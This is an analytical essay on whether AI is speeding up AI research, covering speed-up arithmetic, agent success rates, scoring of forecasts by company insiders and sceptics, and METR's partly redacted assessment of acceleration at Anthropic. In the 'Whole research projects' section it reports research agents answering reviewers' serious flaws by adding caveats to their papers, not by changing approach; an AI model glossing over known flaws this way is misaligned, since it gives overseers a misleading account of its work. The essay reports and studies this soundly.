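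That figure is for researchers, and a company's progress also depends on its computing power. Kwa used a rule of thumb from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. If computing power stays the same, researchers who are 2.5 times as fast make the company progress 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast. To double the company's pace, they would have to be about 3.5 times as fast. On these assumptions, a company could truthfully report that its engineers write eight times as much code even if AI has not doubled the pace of its research.

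### From one person's speed-up to a whole company's

A simpler calculation shows the same effect without an economic model. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI speeds up half of the work by a factor of 12, the whole job goes 1.85 times as fast. If it speeds up 80% of the work by the same factor, the whole job goes 3.75 times as fast.

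| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 4 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 7.7 | 20 |

The share has to be measured by how long the work took before AI, but it is easy to use how long the work takes now. Suppose a researcher now spends half her week on tasks that AI makes 12 times as fast. Those tasks would have taken six weeks without AI, so she seems to be doing 6.5 weeks' work in one. That is correct if she would have done all of them by hand. If she would have skipped most of them because they weren't worth six weeks of her time, she has gained far less. Two honest colleagues who use AI in the same way could report speed-ups of 1.85 and 6.5, if the first means half of her time before AI and the second means half of her time now.

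Researchers can also slow each other down. If they all prepare experiments twice as fast, but the company has no more chips to run them on, the queue gets longer and the company gains little. OpenAI warned in September that progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its figures on coding and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time and computing power was limited. Its researchers were each running more experiments than ever before, but the company had also acquired a lot more computing power.

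This also means that a company's use of AI can rise quickly while its research speeds up only a little. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than a month earlier. That suggests researchers find the agents useful, since they could have used the computing power for something else. But it measures what goes into the research, not how much faster the research gets done.

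The same arithmetic also allows for large speed-ups. When AI speeds up 95% of the work instead of 80%, the largest possible speed-up rises from 5 times to 20 times. A company could therefore see small gains for years and then large ones as AI took over the last few tasks that were slowing it down. The formula also leaves out changes in how researchers work. They may, for instance, run many cheap experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run.

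### How agents do on real tasks

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam used AI companies' own data to make one of the most detailed arguments against their optimism. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimated that AI agents could complete 80% of tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's chart of task lengths, combined with the agents' scores on general tests of ability, would imply tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam concluded that the tests used to forecast rapid self-improvement greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, because their designers choose tidy tasks with answers a computer can score.

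OpenAI's own figures fit the general picture. Its agents still complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, so the tasks they complete 80% of the time must be much shorter. But the 16-minute figure is Naam's, not OpenAI's. He raised the company's figure to allow for tasks that were too vague or impossible, and for faults in the agents' tools. The nine-minute figure is his reading of a chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

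Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, but Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular code could be up to ten times as fast. If the companies use experts' times, adjusting for a tenfold difference would shrink his gaps to factors of about three and four, which are still substantial.

The tasks also change from month to month. OpenAI cautioned that part of its improvement since March might come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The success rate exaggerates the improvement if researchers have learned which tasks suit the agents, but understates it if they now trust the agents with vaguer and harder tasks. In the second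 case, Naam's comparison between June and October would make progress look too slow.

An 80% success rate is also a stricter standard than useful work requires. Suppose an agent completes a six-hour task 35% of the time, and a researcher needs half an hour to check the result and does the whole task by hand if the agent failed. On average the task takes 0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours of her time, a speed-up of 1.4. If failed attempts still save her half the work, it takes 2.45 hours, a speed-up of 2.4. But with the same success rate, if failed attempts are useless and checking takes more than 2.1 hours, the agent slows her down.

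The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's finding in September that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A sceptic can fairly say that AI didn't do these tasks alone, but a researcher who saved five hours by stepping in for ten minutes would still have got most of the benefit. OpenAI didn't say how long the interventions took. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which could have included many failures.

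So neither the companies' success rates nor Naam's task lengths can be converted directly into a speed-up. METR (2026) made this point about its own measurements, writing that an AI that can handle tasks twice as long may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. To calculate a speed-up, a researcher would have to record how much time people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves. Naam's evidence is strong evidence against forecasts that AI will soon complete months of research alone, but much weaker evidence against the claim that AI already makes researchers twice as fast.

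### Whole research projects

Most tests of AI research give the agent a clear goal, such as making a program run faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two papers, one of them about the personas that language models adopt. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as if they were submissions to a leading conference.

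The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The human authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly and drawn conclusions that didn't follow from them.

The agents seem to have lacked judgement more than time or money. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats to their papers instead of trying a different approach.

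Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh on a different approach. However, the agents' own reviews identified many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the study doesn't show what agents could do by the end of 2026.

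Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, also had a position to defend. In 2024 they had argued against deferring to AI insiders, and the rejections support the argument they had already made. But they published the reviews, along with predictions that 12 of the co-authors had made beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about failures wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which suggests that people who study AI from outside the companies can underestimate it too.

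An AI company could also reply that most of its research isn't like this. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on answering open-ended questions and how much comes from improving a known score step by step. Agents are much better at the second kind of work, and a company with enough chips can do a lot of it.

OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labour. Infobae reports that when the company asked researchers about the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people, although AI had helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. A third had no confidence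 that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long. If he is right, the part of research that AI has barely sped up so far could start to shrink, and the company's overall speed-up would move closer to the speed-ups its staff report for themselves.

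## How dated forecasts by insiders and sceptics have turned out

Anyone can check an old forecast without access to a company's computers. If an executive predicted in 2025 what AI would do by 2026, readers can now see how far off the prediction was. That error can combine the effects of bad evidence, wishful thinking and exaggeration.

### Which forecasts count

A forecast can be scored fairly if it has a deadline, it is specific enough to be wrong, and someone other than its author can check the result. The same rules have to apply to everyone. Neither an executive nor a critic can rescue a missed forecast by changing what its terms mean, such as what counts as code or as solving a task.

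Forecasts that give a probability need a different kind of score. A common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Clark's 60% forecast of a fully automated successor by the end of 2028 will score 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A sceptic's 5% forecast would score 0.90 if it happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. A single score means little, because events that really have a 60% chance still fail to happen four times in ten.

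A goal is different from a forecast, so OpenAI could have missed its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 even if no one there had believed anything false.

### Why remembered predictions mislead

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later resigned from OpenAI, published a description of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", but then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. A rise in AI-written propaganda that he predicted didn't materialise. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

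It was still an impressive forecast, but people talk about it because it did well. If 200 people had written such forecasts and each had a 1% chance of doing equally well by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. A critic's collection of executives' worst predictions is also selected by outcome, since it leaves out the dull ones that came true.

Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, scored 12 predictions about that year. She judged ten of them false or probably false, and nine of those ten overestimated AI. But she called her list a convenience sample and warned that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect fast progress.

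Deadlines also distort the comparison. A prediction that AI will automate research by 2027 can be proved wrong in 2027, long before anyone can confirm a prediction that it won't happen before 2045. In the early years, most failed forecasts will therefore be bullish ones. If automated research does arrive early, the sceptics' forecasts will all fail at once.

A fairer method is to choose the speakers and the dates first. A researcher could take the heads of the leading AI companies and an equal number of their best-known critics, collect every dated forecast they made in 2025, and score them all. One reader of Taylor's list suggested writing a program to do this for about 100 AI influencers. No such survey appears to exist. The forecasts in the tables below became known because somebody found them interesting, so they can illustrate kinds of error but can't give a reliable hit rate.

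### What company insiders predicted

Amodei made the best-known forecast in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that this was nowhere near true of the industry. Redwood Research charitably took the forecast to apply only to Anthropic and still doubted that it had come true. Taylor scored it as false and added that the number of lines was the wrong measure.

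The forecast was wrong about the date but right about the direction, at least inside Anthropic. In May 2026, 14 months after Amodei spoke, the company put AI's share of its merged code at over 80%. Yet Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had already called it "pretty much 100%" in January. A forecaster who can choose between such figures afterwards will probably find one that supports the forecast.

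Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* made similar predictions, which the group scored in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that agents that book trips or order food had struggled to find users, but programming agents had taken off. By September 2025 Claude Code was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year. Programmers therefore had something like an AI colleague, though most other office workers did not. Because Altman had said only that this "may" happen, no outcome could have proved him wrong.

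Two less famous forecasts did better. OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that by the summer AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and that formal proof checkers had confirmed them. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. The figure on METR's chart had reached about 16 hours by May.

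| Insider and date | Forecast or goal | Deadline | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human next year" (probably) | End of 2025 | Mostly missed | Taylor |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Partly happened; "may" rules out a miss | AI Futures Project, on similar predictions |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for the industry, doubtful for Anthropic | ITPro, Taylor, Redwood Research |
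| Schrittwieser, 2025 | AI can "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Met, at a 50% success rate on test tasks | METR's measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern (a goal) | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Met | Formal proof checkers |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most software engineering from start to finish in 6 to 12 months | January 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |
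| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |

Whether Schrittwieser's forecast came true depends on what "able" means. By the standard used in METR's chart, it did if a model finishes an eight-hour test task half the time. But in October, OpenAI's agents were completing only 35% of their real four-to-eight-hour research tasks.

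OpenAI's goal of building a research intern poses a different problem, because the company also chose the measurements and announced the result. Interns are expected to need supervision, so the frequent human interventions that OpenAI reported don't show that it missed the goal. But it is unclear what result would have led OpenAI to announce a failure.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will be easier to judge, because the company's recommendations to the White House's science office listed what such systems would be able to do, including matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research tried to make the forecast checkable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and doubted that it would come true on time. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers, which also makes a miss look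 likely unless an unreleased model is much better. Amodei separately said in 2025 that AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks was "quite likely" in two to three years, which gives him until 2027 or 2028. A fair score has to count both dates, because otherwise the company could point to whichever turned out better.

### What sceptics and outside forecasters predicted

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who suspected Anthropic of pre-IPO marketing, made a forecast that clearly came true. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up a list of tasks, and Marcus predicted that no system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass one, the task on reading comprehension.

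In May 2026, Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that he had a "strong intuition" that Anthropic's Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. The index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, and human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives no score for Mythos, but Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1%. If Mythos was about as good, it would have scored under 20% but not under 10%. The top score had been 2.5% eight months earlier, so Marcus could be right about Mythos's score and others could still be right to worry about how fast scores were rising.

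Yann LeCun said at Davos in January 2025 that something better would replace the current kind of language model in perhaps three to five years. That forecast can't be proved wrong before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert underestimated progress, the opposite of Amodei's error, by expecting AI to take until 2030 to reach a score on hard programming problems that a model reached within weeks or months. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Ten months before they were due, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she already thought her software forecasts "much too conservative".

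Ryan Greenblatt's forecast bears most directly on self-improvement. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to make AI progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI*, published in April, Greenblatt estimated that AI was making progress about 1.15 times as fast overall and engineering about 1.6 times as fast. At about that time, Anthropic staff were estimating a fourfold gain in their output. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shared Greenblatt's doubts about that estimate, because it came from an informal survey and programmers had overestimated such gains before.

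METR's November estimate suggests that Greenblatt's forecast was too low. METR put the total acceleration at Anthropic at about 1.9 and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase, which makes AI's part 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. But METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a total of 1.3, which would make AI's part 1.24, well inside Greenblatt's range. His forecast was also for the whole of 2026, while METR's figure describes the autumn, so if AI contributed much less in the spring, the year's average will be closer to what he expected. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

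| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2025 | No system solves more than 4 of the listed tasks | End of 2025 | Correct | Taylor |
| Marcus, May 2026 | Mythos "under 20% and perhaps under 10%" on freelance projects | None given | No score for Mythos; 16.1% for Fable 5 | Human evaluators, as The Decoder reports |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Current language models have three to five years left | 2028 to 2030 | Open | Nobody yet |
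| Surveyed forecasters, for 2025 | 88% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 81%, so too high | AI Futures Project |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, late 2025 | 33% on hard programming problems | End of 2030 | Reached soon after the survey, so far too low | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Several forecasts about software engineering | End of 2026 | Too low | Cotra herself |
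| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up AI progress 1.15 to 1.3 times | End of 2026 | Probably too low | METR's estimate |
| AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more | November 2026 | Probably happened | Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's estimate |

Many of the forecasts for 2025 were too high, and several of those for 2026 were too low, including some by people who worry a great deal about AI. If progress sped up in late 2025, as METR's data suggest, that one surprise could have caused all the errors for 2026, and together they would be little more evidence against sceptics than a single mistake.

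Forecasting test scores accurately also doesn't necessarily mean being right about self-improvement. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect higher scores, but noted that someone who doesn't think the tests measure much can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far away. According to Epoch, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the founders of the startup Mechanize. Scoring their test predictions wouldn't show which of them is right.

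### How AI 2027 has scored

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and has been graded more thoroughly than any executive's forecast. In early 2026, its authors checked its numerical predictions and estimated a pace for each, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

Results on some individual predictions were far from that average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the real lead seemed to be two months at most.

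The overall score depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where events had mostly kept pace, so counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors thought computing power deserved less weight and averaged by category instead, which made their own forecast look worse. A mistake in a graph also affected the score for the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, which had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published.

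At 0.65 times the pace in *AI 2027*, anything the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take about 32 months. The step from automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario spread over 2027, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The scenario they were grading was also never quite their best guess. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific future in detail is useful even if that future is unlikely. The dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began to write, but by publication the group's rough median for an AI that could do any of a leading company's programming had moved to 2028.

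The grade that changed most was for the scenario's prediction most relevant to self-improvement, that AI would be speeding up research on AI software 1.9 times by the end of 2026. In early 2026 the scenario's writers graded progress on this part at only 17% of the predicted pace. Someone who seems to be one of them explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, not because the help had grown so slowly. By November METR's estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier.

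That same month Naam reached nearly the opposite verdict. Judging by the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time, he found AI far behind *AI 2027*'s forecast and falling further behind. Both verdicts could be correct, because the first concerns how fast test scores are rising at Anthropic and Naam's concerns how much work OpenAI's agents can do alone. *AI 2027* would still be wrong, because it predicted rapid gains in both.

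### What a record can show

If a forecaster's errors all lean the same way, chance is an unlikely explanation. If errors in both directions were equally likely, nine or more of ten wrong forecasts would be too optimistic only about 1% of the time. The selection Taylor warned about could explain the pattern in her list, but not in one executive's complete record. Even in a complete record, ten forecasts that all assume the same trend would count as fewer than ten independent ones.

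Even a complete record of an executive's forecasts can't show whether the executive believed them. Suppose two executives each announce ten products as a year away, and every product takes two years. Their records are identical even if one misjudged how long the work would take and the other lied.

How forecasters respond to their errors gives a little more evidence of whether they are sincere. Motivated reasoning should make them move their dates after good news but not after bad news. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, when progress disappointed its forecasters, and earlier in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that AI programming had advanced faster than they expected. Musk, by contrast, predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any person by 2025. In 2025 he moved his deadline back a year and sounded more confident, saying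 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

Loose wording can make a forecast impossible to score. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as Davidad, guessed in 2025 that by December 2026 "the RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed". He is right if AI-assisted research counts as a closed loop, but almost certainly wrong if the loop must run without people. A sceptic predicted in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that AI would still be "not meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year, and "meaningfully" is similarly open to interpretation. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.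 Should they be?* (2026). He gave a date but no numerical probability, so if neither happens, it will be impossible to tell how wrong he was.

Even a carefully worded forecast can be hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews a forecast about whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI then solved open problems, but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. The forecast depended on both skills, and AI had clearly shown only the first.

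### Sealed forecasts

A company could settle some of these questions by writing down what it privately expects, with dates and measurements, and giving the document to an outsider who opens it at the deadline. Nobody would see the forecast until then, so it couldn't impress investors or alarm regulators, and the company would have less reason to exaggerate.

A sealed forecast could also separate exaggeration from honest error, which a public record can't do. Suppose an executive says publicly that AI will make the company's research 4 times as fast within a year, the sealed forecast is 2.5 times, and the true figure is 2. The reporting bias is then a factor of 1.6 (4/2.5). The remaining error, a factor of 1.25 (2.5/2), comes from the evidence and from what the company believed. If the sealed forecast had also been 4, the company would have been sincere and badly wrong.

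The outsider is needed mainly to stop a company from sealing several forecasts, such as 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, and revealing only the one that came true. Publishing a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word, could prove that a document is unchanged but not that it was the only one. Someone independent therefore has to know how many forecasts there are and open all of them. The company would also need to agree on the measurement in advance, or it could dispute the definition of research speed when the forecasts were opened.

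There are a few partial examples of AI companies recording forecasts before the results were known. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had registered a prediction of the model's score on a programming test before training finished, but it published the prediction along with the result. In 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's measurements. METR could compare these with the finished model, though Anthropic supplied them as evidence for an investigation, not as a test of its forecasting.

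When a quantity is hard to define, forecasters can agree on a judge instead. Michael Druggan, who is on Taylor's list, has bet $1,000 that AI will have produced interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030, and he and his opponent will accept the verdict of a mathematician they named in advance. A company and one of its critics could likewise name a judge to decide whether AI has built its own successor.

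## What an outside team found inside Anthropic

Anthropic chose to publish almost every internal figure that outsiders have about its research. In the second half of 2026, it let a team from METR see much more. The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup AI had caused. METR published its answers on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

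### What METR could see

Anthropic asked for the review. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. So Anthropic chose METR and had some idea what METR would find. But it could have picked a friendlier reviewer, since METR had said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence on a related question was inadequate.

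METR's team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and put in about as many hours as two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic's researchers about fifteen times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included:

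- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- records of how efficiently Anthropic had trained its models over the years, and how much computing power it had used;
- headcounts, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own;
- forecasts of how a future model would perform.

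The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to share relevant information. METR dealt mostly with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably saved METR from many mistakes, but it also meant that METR relied partly on the company's own experts to tell it what to look at.

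Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR's findings therefore depend on Anthropic's test results being correct.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so it could not confirm Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety work.

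METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models and free tokens (the units they charge by). Anthropic supplied tokens for this project too, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict of interest checked this person's work.

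### How the growth rate comes out of test scores

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR needs an index because the tests keep changing, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few in common. Gains on different tests are also hard to compare, since a rise from 50% to 60% may be easy on one test and very hard on another.

Epoch's method is to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In simplified form, it assumes that a model's score on a test is

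score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one point better scores 73% and a model three points better scores 95%. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, which puts models that never took the same test on one scale.

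METR then estimated that the score of Anthropic's best model on this scale rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the period "between October 2023 and October 2025".

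The estimate changes a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure in October, without its newest models | About 1.7 times |
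| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR also had reasons beyond the index for settling on 2, but some of them are in the part that readers can't see.

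Tests that have become too easy make this worse. In the formula above, going from 98% to 99% on a test takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to about 67%. If a strong model gains one question in a hundred by luck, or loses one because the answer key is wrong, its estimated ability can change a lot. METR warned that Anthropic's tests were increasingly too easy in this way.

The unreleased models that raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 also helped METR judge whether Anthropic's faster progress was a one-time jump or a lasting change, which one good model couldn't show. After a single lucky breakthrough, Anthropic's models would have jumped to a higher level and then improved at the old pace. The newer models kept improving faster than that, so a lasting change looked more likely.

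### Why METR gave AI most of the credit

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It did not use a formula to reach this figure, and called it substantially uncertain.

The team began with a reason to expect no acceleration. The argument appears in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of part of METR's report. Each improvement in a model tends to be harder to find than the last, and progress has depended heavily on companies using more and more computing power. Just keeping up the old pace should therefore take growing effort, and to double it, Anthropic must have greatly increased something.

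METR could check Anthropic's records, and it was confident that the computing power used for training, the obvious candidate, had not grown any faster than before. This is probably the firmest result in the assessment, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how useful AI is. Other candidates remain, such as more researchers, better ideas, more computing power for experiments, or help from AI.

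In interviews with METR, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration AI had caused. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

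In informal polls, staff also said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR gave this very little weight.

The conclusion about self-improvement depends heavily on attributing 80% of the growth to AI, which makes AI's contribution about 1.7. If the researcher who credited hiring was right and AI caused only 40% of the growth, its contribution would be 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.36. That would be only slightly more than Greenblatt had expected for the year, although the index would show the same growth.

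The higher figure has some support from Kwa, who also estimated about 1.7 for the company as a whole but used different evidence, Anthropic's code figures. However, he works at METR, and both calculations contain a guess that could easily be wrong by a third.

### Faster research is still done by people

METR found that AI was assisting research at Anthropic but not recursively improving itself. Staff told the team that AI sped up research mainly by helping people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early indications that it might do so soon.

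METR also checked whether further progress was likely to stop within the next 12 months for lack of training data, computing power for training or experiments, or new ways to make training more efficient. It saw no evidence of a significant obstacle. Many readers found this more alarming than the doubling, because a company without such obstacles could accelerate again.

But METR said it was not confident about this. Its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detail, so another month of data might have changed it again. Readers can't judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the obstacles.

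### The redactions

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, describe its level of access, and say whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. The findings did depend on removed information, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

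METR published a table of what it had seen but couldn't disclose. The table included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of the forecasts and possible obstacles. A few of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

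McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Besides commercial secrecy, he cited the danger that publishing the details could mean "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

The defence is plausible, because a company that has found a way to double its pace has good reason to keep it secret, whether it cares more about safety or money. But a company whose evidence was weaker than its claims could give the same explanation, and readers couldn't tell the difference. Most of the assurance comes from METR, which saw the evidence and still reached its conclusion.

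Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the full case was stronger than the public one. METR said it found the evidence missing from the public case more informative. But it also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. A reader who saw everything might become more confident in the doubling, or might side with the team members who disagreed. Mowshowitz also relayed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone other than the company decide who sees the evidence.

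McCandlish said Anthropic would publish in the following weeks its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The analysis could reveal a little more than METR was allowed to, but Anthropic would again choose what to include.

### Who changed their minds

After seeing Anthropic's internal data, most of the METR staff on the project thought the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, though some still disagreed. The team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes the majority's view better evidence than if they had believed it from the start.

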